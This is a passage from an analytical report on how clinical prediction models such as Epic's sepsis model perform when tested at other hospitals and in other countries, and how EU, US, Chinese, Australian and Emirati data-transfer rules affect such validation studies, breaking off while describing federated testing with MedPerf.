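The rest of the gap has much to do with timing. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at noon and orders a blood culture. The model's score jumps at 1 p.m. because the order is now in the record, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 3 p.m. A test that counts every score before 3 p.m. credits the model with two hours' warning, although the doctor suspected an infection an hour before the score rose.

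*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. The researchers took an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had recognised the problem. In 85% of sepsis stays, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then scored the model three times, each time with an earlier cut-off.

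| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model does better than Epic advertised when judged on the whole hospital stay, but no better than chance when judged on the period when a warning would be most useful. Some of the drop may reflect how little a record contains so early in a stay. But when the researchers discarded the scores that followed a single kind of order, the AUC fell most for blood cultures, to 0.53. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect the clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis.

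All three rows come from one hospital and one version of the model. To find this fault, a tester needs to know exactly when each order and score entered the record, and where the patients live hardly matters. A tester with data from ten countries could have missed it if the data had only one entry per patient per day.

### The same model at other hospitals

The Michigan result might not have been typical, so researchers from three American universities tested the model on more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022 at nine hospitals in one US network. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained each hospital's result for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUCs ran from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

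The Epic sepsis model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis had AUCs of 0.54 and 0.56, while the two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%, both had AUCs of 0.72. The pattern has exceptions, since a hospital with a sepsis rate of 8.2% had an AUC of 0.70, higher than the 0.60 at a hospital with a rate of 6.5%.

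The frequency of a disease does not in itself change the AUC, as the invented example of countries A and B showed. The researchers suggest instead that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. Hospitals that treat such patients also tend to have more sepsis, so sepsis is often harder to distinguish where it is more common.

The 0.18 gap between the best and worst of these hospitals is nearly five times the average loss of 0.037 that Rockenschaub and colleagues found when intensive care models moved to a new hospital. An outsider might have called the model mediocre after testing it only at one of the best hospitals, or would have called it useless after testing it only at the worst. Testing at several hospitals in one country can therefore show a lot about how a model performs on different patients. Testing at these hospitals also made the Michigan result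 much harder to dismiss as a product of local settings.

### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out, and released it in 2022. It combines many small decision trees and uses the Sepsis-3 definition. A hospital can also train the model on its own past records, which changes what a test of the model means.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, covers 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The old version kept running silently, so the researchers could compare it with the new one on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics,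 a lactate test or a culture, so Epic seems to have fixed much of the timing problem.

The sites still differed in ways that matter to a hospital relying on another's result. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%. Depending on the site, between 13% and 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis. MetroHealth in Ohio had the highest AUC but not the most reliable alerts, because sepsis was rarest there.

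The figures also leave out some of the hardest cases. The new version needs a blood count to give a dependable score in a patient's first hour, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. This removed about 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. A clinician at Michigan would regard many of those patients as missed, but the model's AUC does not include them.

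Each of the four sites ran the same analysis on its own records, and the researchers compared the results without moving patient data between sites. But each site had first trained the model on its own patients, so the study tested four related models and could not assess the version that Epic supplies before local training. A foreign hospital that wants to buy the model can learn that this training method worked at four large American health systems, but not how the model would perform after training on the hospital's own patients.

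Dutta and colleagues tested the new version before any clinician at their hospitals had seen a score. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the Boston area, trained it on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023, then ran it silently on 198,494 more between March and August 2024. This is close to what Youssef and colleagues recommend, and it shows that domestic data can reveal problems before adoption if a hospital is willing to wait. The approach can also require a lot of data. The hospital in B, with 1,000 patients, would need about 250 times as many to match the training set alone.

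Their results also show how the choice of patients can make a model look good. Under Sepsis-3 the AUC was 0.89 overall, but 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Almost none of these patients had sepsis, and many were easy to recognise as low-risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. Two countries could report very different AUCs for the same model just because one included emergency visits and the other did not.

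When the Michigan paper appeared, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) worried in an editorial, *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, that hospitals might become unable to validate more complex models locally. So far, large American centres have managed to do so. But an unfavourable test on a country's own records does not make its hospitals stop using a model. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan paper, more than 100 organisations still used the old version of the Epic model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

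### How often performance drops, and whose patients reveal it

Patel and colleagues compared Epic's figures for several of its other prediction models with results from outside tests. They found 22 studies in a search up to August 2025 and pooled the AUCs where more than one study had tested the same model.

| Epic's model | Epic's AUC | AUC in outside tests | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
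| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |

Every model performed worse on outside data, but the drop varied greatly. Two models' scores fell by 0.01, which could easily be chance, while those of the models for missed appointments and end-of-life care fell by 0.15 and 0.13. Rockenschaub and colleagues found similarly uneven drops in intensive care.

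The pooled figures are less reliable than they look. Nine of the eleven sepsis results come from the single network of nine hospitals, and the other two are from Michigan in overlapping periods, so some patients are probably counted twice. Some of the end-of-life studies covered only people with cancer, so part of that drop may reflect patients whose outcomes are unusually hard to predict. All the models come from one company, and other companies' models may perform better or worse.

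Only one of the review's 40 results came from outside the United States. That result came from a test of the readmission model on 23,116 admissions at the Cantonal Hospital in Lucerne, Switzerland, where the AUC was 0.69. American results for the same model ranged from 0.51, among patients receiving intravenous antibiotics at home, to 0.76 at a hospital in Raleigh. In this case, using the model on another continent affected its performance less than using it on an unusual group of Americans.

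Patel and colleagues nevertheless listed the Swiss study among those with a serious risk of bias, because Swiss patients differ from Americans and the result might not reflect performance in the United States. That is a sensible concern for an American hospital, but whether a dataset is a poor choice for a test depends on who will use the model. For a hospital in Zurich, the Swiss study would be the most useful of the 22, and the American studies would call for caution.

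The reviews of radiology software and intensive care models described earlier found the same shortage of varied test data. Such reviews can show that models often perform worse at a new hospital, but they include too few foreign results to show how much further performance drops when that hospital is in another country.

### Models tested on another country's patients

One model that did cross a border is the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction (SERP), which researchers in Singapore developed to help emergency departments decide who needs care first. It estimates the risk of death by adding up points for a few items that staff routinely collect at triage. In *Development and Assessment of an Interpretable Machine Learning Triage Tool*, Xie and colleagues (2021) found that SERP beat several older scores on Singaporean patients, including the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), a simple bedside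 tool.

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *An external validation study of the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction (SERP)*, then applied SERP to 285,523 emergency visits at Samsung Medical Center in South Korea. For death in hospital, the 30-day version of SERP had an AUC of 0.813, against 0.717 for the official Korean triage scale and 0.764 for MEWS. For death within 30 days, the AUC was 0.795 for SERP and 0.797 for MEWS. These figures come from the paper's detailed results, which differ slightly from its abstract.

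The new score still worked in Korea, but it no longer outperformed MEWS on the outcome this version was designed to predict. A Korean hospital already using MEWS would want to know this before paying to switch, and it would not have learned it from Singapore's data. The researchers suggest that Korea may need its own version.

The difference is harder to attribute to Korea itself, because Samsung Medical Center is a large specialist hospital in a big city, and about a third of the patients in the study had cancer. Another Korean hospital might have been more like the one in Singapore. The study also wasn't an independent test, because Xie, who led the development of SERP, co-wrote it.

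The test did not require any patient data to leave the country, because a list of points is easy to send abroad and the Korean records came from the hospital's own data warehouse. In a later study, *Inter hospital external validation of interpretable machine learning based triage score*, three Korean hospitals each built their own version of SERP and tested it at the other two. They did this without sharing patient data because all three had converted their records to a common format. The lowest AUC for death within two days was 0.899, which suggests that scores built in one Korean hospital can work well in others. This figure is not comparable with the earlier ones, which concern later deaths.

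In one study of liver cancer risk, an AUC would not have shown what mattered in practice. The Toronto hepatocellular carcinoma risk index estimates which patients with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) will develop liver cancer. Hospitals could use it to spare low-risk patients regular screening. *External validation of the Toronto hepatocellular carcinoma risk index* tested it on 2,491 patients at the Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. The concordance index, a version of the AUC for events that happen over time, was 0.69, and calibration was good. Patients in the high-risk group developed cancer at about seven times the rate of those in the low-risk group.

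But only 131 of the Swedish patients, or 5%, fell into the low-risk group. Even if the index is right about all of them, a Swedish hospital that used it to reduce screening would still have to screen the other 95%. A country with younger patients or different causes of cirrhosis might be able to skip screening for a much larger share. A hospital can only find out its own share from data on the patients it treats, which the Swedish hospital already had.

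The tuberculosis tests described earlier offer stronger evidence that an established result can fail in a new population. A South African clinic using the earlier threshold for the Dutch product CAD4TB would have missed more than one case in three, when it expected to miss one in ten. The test also gave little evidence that software works best where it was made, since a South Korean product ranked first and a South African one ranked near the bottom.

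Here the records did move, which made it much easier to compare a dozen companies' products on identical images. But they didn't have to move for someone to find that CAD4TB's threshold was wrong, since a South African team with the software could have discovered this at home.

### What foreign records add

In all these cases, the useful test data came from patients in the place where somebody wanted to use the model. Records from Michigan showed how the sepsis model worked there, and X-rays from South Africa showed how tuberculosis software worked there. Those X-rays were foreign data for the Dutch and Korean companies but domestic data for the South African health department. A country that wants to know whether a model works on its own people mainly needs its own data, which its own testers can still use under an export ban.

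Other countries' data are useful for a different reason. Testing a model on them can reveal problems before anyone at home has installed it. But for this purpose the hospital in B needs only the result of the foreign test, which can be published without the patient records. Any hospital in the world could read in 2021 that Epic's model had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If A's hospitals test the model and publish what they find, B can benefit even if neither country lets any patient records leave.

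The same is largely true of finding out whether a failure is general. One bad result may come from an atypical hospital, a badly chosen threshold or an unusual definition of the disease. Several bad results from different countries would make those explanations less plausible, and each country could produce its result separately, as the four American health systems did. The testers have to agree in advance on which patients to include, how to define the disease and which predictions to count, because otherwise differences between the results may come from the methods. The sepsis studies show that any one of these choices can change an AUC by 0.09 or more.

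However, this assumes that each country has someone who can run the test and is free to publish the result. The known failures come disproportionately from places with such people. Michigan had the records, the scores, a team of data scientists and permission to publish an embarrassing result. If the same model had failed in a country with closed records and no such team, there would probably be no paper about it. So the most famous failure, which researchers exposed with domestic data, is weak evidence that domestic data are generally enough.

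Restrictions on moving records can do real harm here. Suppose B has no group able to evaluate the sepsis model, and the university in C offers to do it. If B's rules deny the university access to the records, the model won't be tested on B's patients, and results from A are a poor substitute if B's patients are sicker or its doctors order blood cultures at a different stage. The harm is much smaller if B has capable testers of its own, or if the university can run the test without moving the records out of B. For rare conditions, even a well-staffed country may have too few cases and may need to combine its evidence with that of other countries.

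## What the rules allow and forbid in a validation study

Whether the university in C can run its test under B's rules depends on which country B is. Suppose the university wants to test a diagnostic model on 50,000 records from hospitals in B. Each record contains a patient's age, laboratory results, scans and final diagnosis, but no genetic data, and a code replaces the patient's name. The hospitals could send the records to C, let the university's staff log in, or run the model themselves and send back only the results.

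The European Union, the United States, China and Australia all restrict some forms of this study, but none bans every form. Their conditions depend on where C is, whether anyone could identify the patients and, in the United States and China, how many patients there are.

### Sending European records abroad

If B is in the European Union, its hospitals need a lawful ground to use the records in research, even if the researcher also works in B. A separate chapter of the GDPR applies when the records go to a country outside the European Economic Area (the Union plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Transfers of Personal Data to Third Countries or International Organisations*, that chapter is meant to stop a transfer from undermining the protection that people have at home.

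If C has an adequacy decision, as Switzerland does, the hospitals need no further safeguard. The decision for the United States covers only organisations that certify under a special framework, and few universities can. If C has no adequacy decision, the hospitals and the university can usually sign the standard contract clauses. The hospitals must then check whether C's authorities could override the contract, for example by demanding the records, and add protections if so.

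In April 2026 the EDPB (2026), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, approved a certification seal as another tool for data transfers. A university with the seal would still have to make binding commitments to the hospitals. The seal may therefore be of little help to foreign public bodies whose own laws stop them from signing the standard clauses.

The GDPR's remaining exceptions are narrow and meant for occasional transfers, as ISW Legal's *Derogations for specific situations* explains. One is the patient's explicit consent, but to get it the hospitals would have to trace and ask 50,000 people, many of them treated years ago. Those who answered might also differ from the rest in ways that distort the test.

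Logging in from C counts as a transfer too, so it needs the same safeguards. The university's staff could avoid a transfer by travelling to B and working at the hospital. Alternatively, the hospitals could run the model themselves and send back its sensitivity, its AUC and a table of counts. Figures that don't identify anyone are not personal data, so the hospitals can send them anywhere.

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. It is not settled how far a hospital could rely on this ruling when exporting detailed medical records. An unusual combination of dates and diagnoses in such records may identify a patient even without a name.

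In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that data should not necessarily count as personal just because somebody could use them to identify a person, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. That could have made it much easier to send coded records to a university that does not hold the key. The member states kept the existing definition in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) describes that position as streamlining the rules. The European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The existing definition stays in place until Parliament and the member states agree.

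The BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents European medical societies, complains that institutions hesitate to share data or approve research for fear of legal consequences, although the GDPR often permits the work. It gives no figures, so it is hard to know how many studies this prevents. If institutions often misread the GDPR, clearer guidance would help testers without a change in the law. The EDPB adopted *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) in April, though only as a draft for consultation.

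### The European Health Data Space

From March 2029, researchers will have a second way to get access to European health records. The *Regulation on the European Health Data Space* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2025) requires every member state to appoint a health data access body, a public office that decides who may use health records for purposes other than the patient's own care. The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on such secondary use apply from March 2029, and those for genetic and clinical trial data apply from 2031.

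The biggest change for testers is that hospitals must supply the records an access body asks for. Today a hospital can decline even when sharing would be lawful. Under the regulation, an access body can fine a hospital for each day it is late or deliberately obstructs the use of its data.

Article 53 lists the purposes for which an access body may grant access, including the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms" in medical devices and AI systems. The testing must be part of scientific research that contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care. The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026) stresses this condition in its comments on the planned reforms. If the university means to publish its independent test of a diagnostic model, the test should easily meet the condition. Public authorities have a separate ground for using the records, which is to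 protect patient safety, and they may have a third party do the work, so a regulator worried about a product could commission the university to test it.

The university would apply for a data permit under Article 68. It would have to show that it needs these records, has suitable expertise and can prevent misuse. The regulation also sets time limits.

| Step | Normal limit | With extensions |
|---|---|---|
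| Access body decides on a complete application | 3 months | 6 months |
| Hospitals deliver the records to the access body | 3 months | 6 months |
| Access body makes the records available | 2 months | 2 months, or longer if it sets a later date |
| Total | 8 months | 14 months or more |

Eight months is long enough for the software to change if the vendor releases a new version twice a year. But a permit can last up to ten years, with one extension of up to ten more. If the application covers later versions, the university could test each one on the same patients. That would show whether the software had improved, but not whether it still suited the hospitals' current patients.

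Under Article 73, permit holders can work on the records only in a secure processing environment. The access body admits the people named in the permit, logs their activity and checks what they want to take out. Permit holders may download only non-personal data, such as a table of results. The data in the environment is anonymised by default, but the university can have coded records if it shows that anonymised ones would not be enough. Testing a diagnostic model may well require coded records if the model uses dates or rare findings.

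If a model runs on the vendor's server, the university cannot send it patient records from the environment, so the vendor would have to supply a copy that runs inside. The regulation gives access bodies power over hospitals that withhold data, but no similar power over vendors that refuse to supply a copy.

Article 69 offers a lighter procedure, in which the applicant never sees the records and receives only anonymised statistics. The access body has three months to assess the request and should, where possible, provide the result within another three. This would work well for finding out how common a disease is among B's patients, which the university needs to know to estimate the positive predictive value. It is less clear that the university could use the procedure to test the model, because the article provides for statistics about the records but does not oblige the access body to run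 an applicant's software on them.

The regulation requires two kinds of disclosure that make it more useful for independent testing than a right of access alone. Users must publish their results within 18 months of finishing their work, although an access body can extend this, for example while a journal considers the paper. A vendor that tested its product this way could not lawfully withhold a bad result. Access bodies must also publish each refusal, with reasons, within 30 working days. A ministry that wanted to protect a favoured product could still find a pretext for refusing access, but it would have to make it public.

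Patients can opt out of secondary use without giving a reason. If many did, and they were younger or healthier than the rest, the 50,000 records would no longer represent B's patients. A hospital testing the model on its own records as part of its ordinary work might not be missing these patients' records.

### Open inside, harder outside

The regulation makes it much simpler for a university in the Union to test a model in several countries. A team in Lisbon that wanted records from Finland, Poland and Greece would submit one application, which the system would forward to all three access bodies. Each body would still make its own decision, but it could recognise a permit that another had issued. The European Commission can also provide one secure environment for data from several member states. Small samples are a serious problem for a single hospital, but they would be less of a problem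 if researchers could combine cases from 27 countries.

A university outside the Union has much less access, because it cannot apply in its own name unless its country obtains recognition from the Commission. Cervera de la Cruz, Hazel and colleagues (2026), in *Driving AI Health Innovation through the European Health Data Space*, therefore advise American researchers to work through a European partner. The partner could run the test and share the results. If staff in C wanted to log in themselves, the permit would have to name them, and the GDPR's transfer rules would also apply. Article 90 lets each member state add conditions on access from abroad.

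Article 87 requires access bodies, and the trusted hospitals that may act for them, to store and process personal records in the Union or in a country with an adequacy decision. This is data localisation in the strict sense, but it applies to the organisations that prepare and provide records for research. For records used in care, Article 86 lets each member state require storage in the Union, which could affect hospitals that want to use a model hosted elsewhere.

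Article 88 extends the controls to some anonymous data, which the GDPR does not regulate. Under the GDPR, data are anonymous if nobody could identify the patients by means that people are reasonably likely to use. Article 88 covers the remaining risk that somebody could identify them by more unusual means, particularly if the patients are few or scattered, or if technology is about to improve. A breakdown that includes four children with a rare disease might raise this concern, but a result for 50,000 people with pneumonia should not. Cervera de la Cruz and colleagues explain that the Commission will set the conditions for exporting such data in a further act, which could include limits on their reuse and, in exceptional cases, a ban.

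Together, these rules make it easier to move health data between member states and harder to move it out of the Union. The Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank, goes further and calls the ability to transfer European data into pooled global datasets "a legal liability". It expects the Union to move towards local storage and federated systems over the next five years. This is a fair description of the direction, but it exaggerates how much the new regulation restricts. Article 1 does not affect access that institutions arrange by contract. In 2030, a Spanish hospital could still send coded records to a university in Chile under the standard clauses if Spanish law allowed it. The university would lose only the advantages of the new system, above all the hospital's duty to cooperate.

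Much of the detail is still missing, including exactly which anonymous results will need special treatment. The Commission published draft technical rules for the cross-border network in September 2026 and took comments until the end of that month, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026). The reforms that the Council and Parliament are negotiating would also merge parts of the Data Governance Act, on which Article 88 relies, into another act, as EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* (2026) describes.

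### The American rule on bulk data

American law has traditionally put fewer limits on moving health data across borders. HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, limits who may disclose a patient's records but has no separate rule against sending them abroad. Once a hospital has de-identified the records by one of HIPAA's methods, the law no longer applies to them. Some states are stricter. Since 2023, Florida has required many healthcare providers to keep any records stored off-site within the United States or Canada. But in most of the country, a hospital could send 50,000 de-identified records to a foreign university without asking any federal agency.

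That changed for some destinations in April 2025, when a national security rule began restricting deals that would give certain countries access to large amounts of Americans' personal data. The Justice Department, which wrote the rule, applied it to six countries: Russia, Iran, Venezuela, North Korea, Cuba and China. It treats Hong Kong and Macau as part of China. The rule also covers organisations based in those countries or at least half owned by them, people who live there, and foreign employees of such organisations wherever they live. It would not normally affect a university in Kenya, but it would affect a Kenyan laboratory with a Chinese majority owner.

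The rule applies above a threshold, which depends on the kind of data.

| Data | Number of Americans |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | More than 100 |
| Other molecular data, such as proteins | More than 1,000 |
| Fingerprints, facial images and other biometric identifiers | More than 1,000 |
| Health or financial data | More than 10,000 |
| Certain personal identifiers | More than 100,000 |

Precise location data also has a threshold, set at 1,000 devices. A test on 50,000 patients is well above the threshold for health data. The hospital could not avoid that threshold by sending ten batches of 5,000, because it applies to the total transferred over the previous 12 months. If the records included the genomes of 101 patients, the lowest threshold would apply to the whole dataset.

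The rule covers data even when it has been anonymised, coded or encrypted, so it can apply to records that HIPAA no longer protects and that the GDPR might not protect either. Privacy laws can exempt records that don't identify anyone, but the Justice Department fears that a foreign state could combine large datasets to learn about individuals or groups.

The rule prohibits data brokerage with the six countries, which means selling data, licensing access to it or making similar commercial arrangements. It also prohibits most deals that give those countries access to genetic and other molecular data in bulk. It restricts contracts with vendors, employees and investors, which may go ahead only if the American side follows government security requirements, including access controls, encryption and keeping data to a minimum.

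If C were China, the hospital could not sell or license the 50,000 records to the university. It might be able to pay the university to run the test under the security requirements, but these could leave the testers with too little detail to check a doubtful diagnosis. The rule may not cover a free exchange between researchers, because it targets commercial transactions. A cautious hospital could still refuse, since it is not always clear whether a research agreement counts as a licence. The civil penalty can reach $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, according to *DOJ's Bulk Sensitive Personal Data Rule* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

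The rule can also hinder Americans who want to test a Chinese product. If the product runs only on the vendor's servers in China, a hospital that sends it more than 10,000 patients' records is giving a Chinese company access under a vendor contract. The hospital would have to adopt the required security measures, have an annual audit and keep records for ten years. If the company supplied a copy that ran in the hospital and sent nothing back, the hospital could test it without giving the company any patient data.

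For a university outside the six countries, the main burden is a contractual ban on passing the records on to any of the six. An American hospital must include this ban when it sells or licenses the records to a foreign buyer.

### Exemptions and the NIH

Several exemptions cover tests of medical products, but most suit companies better than independent testers. One allows de-identified or coded data to go to the six countries when a regulator requires the data to approve a drug or device or to keep it on the market. Another covers clinical investigations that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates or that support an application to the FDA. A related exemption covers data on how products perform in ordinary care when the FDA's authorisation depends on those data.

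An American company could therefore send patient data to a Chinese regulator to get its diagnostic software approved in China, but a Chinese university that wanted to license the same records to check the company's claims could not rely on that exemption. Morgan Lewis warns that the exemption for clinical investigations is also narrow and may not cover exploratory research outside the trial's protocol. It would not apply to a model that hospitals use without any FDA involvement.

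The Justice Department's rule has a broader exemption for federally funded research. It does not apply to official government business, including the work of grantees and transactions under a federal grant or contract. If an NIH grant paid for the test and for sharing records with the Chinese university, the rule would not prevent either.

But since 4 April 2025 the NIH has also barred institutions in the same six countries from its controlled-access repositories, the databases that researchers can use only with approval. They hold mainly genetic data, often linked to health records, along with some cancer registry data. The ban has no minimum number of patients, so a Chinese university could not use even 50 records from these databases to test a model. A university in Brazil or Germany could still apply. An approved user outside the six countries could run the model and publish the summary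 results.

The main provisions of the Justice Department's rule were still in place in July 2026, when Morgan Lewis described it as fully in effect. In June, a congressional committee had questioned five large drug companies about their clinical trials in China, and a federal court had allowed a privacy lawsuit based on an alleged breach of the rule to proceed. Both events gave hospital lawyers more reason to oppose sharing data with testers, though neither changed what a hospital may lawfully share.

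### China

China controls the export of ordinary health data and genetic data under separate laws. Its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 treats health information as sensitive and still applies to a record when a code replaces the person's name. Since March 2024, an institution that exports sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 people in a calendar year can generally use a standard contract or obtain a certificate. For 10,000 or more, it must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China.

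A Chinese hospital that wanted to send the 50,000 records to C would need the assessment. If six hospitals sent about 8,300 records each, each might stay below the limit, but the rules forbid splitting an export to avoid an assessment. New measures that took effect on 1 January 2026 make the certificate route easier to use, but only for exports too small to need an assessment, so they would not help this study.

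The procedure would also apply if the university logged in from abroad, because China counts remote access to data stored in the country as an export. Health ministry measures from 2014 also forbid institutions to store population health information on foreign servers. Running the model in a Chinese hospital is much simpler. The 2024 rules exempt data from international academic cooperation if they contain neither personal information nor "important data", which covers information whose leak could endanger national security or public health. A table of test results should usually qualify for this exemption.

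China's rules on human genetic resources would apply if the model used gene sequences. They cover biological samples and the genetic information derived from them, but rules issued in 2023 exclude clinical data and images, so a test on laboratory results and scans would not be covered. A foreign university that wanted to test a cancer model on Chinese genomes would need a Chinese partner and, depending on the project, approval from the authorities. Before sharing the genetic information abroad, the Chinese partner would have to notify the authorities and give them a copy. Sequencing data on more than 500 people would also need a security review.

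Morgan Lewis says the Chinese regulations conflict directly with American law. Article 24 gives the Chinese partner in a joint project full access to all records and requires a backup in China, but the American rule may require the US partner to deny that access. A joint study of a model on patients from both countries might therefore be unable to comply with both countries' rules unless each side kept its own records and shared only results. In May 2026, China published draft changes to its rules on genetic resources, which Morgan Lewis thinks could substantially alter the requirements.

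Article 36 of China's Data Security Law could also make a result harder to check afterwards. It forbids giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement authorities without official approval. If the university published a bad result, the vendor sued it in C, and the court demanded the underlying records, the Chinese hospital would need that approval before handing them over.

### Australia and the United Arab Emirates

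Australia's My Health Records Act is much less flexible. Section 77 bans the national system's operator and several kinds of registered contractor from holding or processing its records abroad, with no standard contract or threshold that a researcher could use instead. If the 50,000 records came from this system, nobody could send them to C, and staff in C could not log in to analyse them.

A 2018 government framework for research use of the system likewise requires the data to stay in Australia but allows analyses and reports to go abroad. A foreign researcher must work with an Australian applicant, so the Australian partner would have to run the model and send the results to the university.

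The ban covers only one national system. A hospital's own files fall under ordinary privacy laws, which generally allow them to be sent abroad under certain conditions. Those files are also better test data for many diagnostic models. Imaging software, for example, has to be tested on scans, but the national system holds radiologists' reports rather than the scans themselves.

The United Arab Emirates has a broader law. Since 2019 it has barred organisations from storing, processing or transferring health information abroad if it relates to services provided in the country, whichever hospital holds it, unless a ministerial decision allows it. A 2021 decision lists exceptions, including one for scientific research that follows the country's rules. A university abroad might therefore obtain records from Dubai that it could never obtain from Australia's national system, even though the Emirati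 law restricts far more data. A hospital that only wanted to try out a model hosted abroad would need a different exception.

### The risks behind the rules

These rules respond to at least three worries, backed by evidence of uneven quality. The best supported is that removing names does not always hide people's identities. In 2016 the Australian government published de-identified billing records for about a tenth of the population. Researchers at the University of Melbourne soon broke the encryption of the doctors' identity numbers, and the government withdrew the data. The researchers later showed they could also identify some patients by matching the records with public facts, such as the dates of operations and births. Cervera de la Cruz and colleagues note that AI makes this kind of matching easier.

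This is a good argument against publishing detailed records or sending out copies that nobody can control. It gives less support for treating national borders as decisive, since the researchers who identified the Australians were in Australia. A secure processing environment reduces the risk by keeping every copy under supervision, wherever the user is.

A second worry is that foreign governments will use health data for espionage or blackmail. The Justice Department cites a 2020 intelligence assessment that foreign adversaries were getting better at analysing personal data to target and influence people, and congressional reports on Chinese companies' access to Americans' genetic and health data. These sources support the claim that China and others want such data and could exploit them. The department's summary describes no case of someone using research records to harm a patient, although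 a government might well keep such cases secret.

In 2019 American prosecutors charged members of a hacking group in China over the theft of data on nearly 80 million people from the health insurer Anthem. Rules on contracts and exports would not have stopped the hackers, because they broke into the company's computers. Such rules can still close the legal market for the same data and reduce the number of places it could be stolen from.

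The third worry is loss of control. European law is meant to preserve patients' rights after their data leave Europe, because a German patient may have no practical way to challenge misuse in a country without an independent regulator. China regards genetic material as a national resource, and in 2015 it penalised the genomics company BGI and a Shanghai hospital after genetic information went abroad without approval during a project with the University of Oxford. The case shows that exports had escaped the government's supervision, but not that any patient was harmed.

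None of these cases began with a test of a diagnostic model. The risks still apply if the hospitals send 50,000 detailed records to C, because the university's copy could leak like any other. They are much smaller if only a sensitivity, an AUC and some large counts cross the border. The rules broadly reflect this difference, but not perfectly. The American rule, for example, depends more on who receives the records than on how well they are protected.

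### The study under each set of rules

In the table, "allowed" means that the law permits the activity if the hospitals have met the ordinary conditions for research, such as ethical approval. "Conditional" means that the law requires a further contract, permit, assessment or partner.

| Records and tester | Hospitals send the records | Tester logs in from abroad | Model runs beside the records and only results leave |
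|---|---|---|---|
| EU records under the GDPR, tester in a country with an adequacy decision | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| EU records under the GDPR, tester in another non-EU country | Conditional: standard clauses or another safeguard | Conditional: the same | Allowed if the results identify nobody |
| European Health Data Space from 2029, tester in the EU | Barred: personal records stay in the secure environment | Conditional: data permit | Conditional: data permit |
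| European Health Data Space from 2029, tester outside the EU | Barred | Conditional: recognition of the tester's country or an EU partner, plus the GDPR's transfer rules | Conditional: usually an EU partner, with possible limits on risky anonymous results |
| US hospital records, tester outside the six countries | Allowed for de-identified records, with a ban on passing them on if the deal is commercial | Allowed on the same terms | Allowed |
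| US hospital records, tester in one of the six countries | Barred if sold or licensed; conditional under a vendor contract; unpaid research may fall outside the rule | The same | Allowed if the tester gets no access to the records |
| NIH controlled-access data, tester in one of the six countries | Barred | Barred | Conditional: an approved user elsewhere runs the test |
| Chinese records without genetic data | Conditional: security assessment | Conditional: security assessment | Allowed if the results contain no personal or important data |
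| Australia's national record system | Barred | Barred | Conditional: an approved Australian partner runs the test |

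## Sending the model to the data

Data rules restrict a test least when hospitals run the model on their own records and send out only the results. But the university in C would then have to find the sepsis model's faults without seeing any patient records.

### How MedPerf works

When several hospitals test a model this way, they need to run the same test. MedPerf is free software for organising these federated evaluations. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes how a consortium of companies, universities and hospitals in 13 countries built it. It was first used in radiology and surgery, but it can also handle patient records. If the university used it to test A's model at ten hospitals in B, the test would run as follows.

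1. The university forms a committee, which may include clinicians, regulators and patients' representatives. The committee decides which patients to include, how to label them and how to measure performance.
2. Each hospital labels its own patients and runs a shared program that converts their records to a common format, looks for anomalies and calculates summary statistics. Staff see these statistics before deciding whether to share them.
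3. The company in A packs its model into a container, a bundle of software with everything the model needs to run on another organisation's computer. After a trial run, the committee approves the container.
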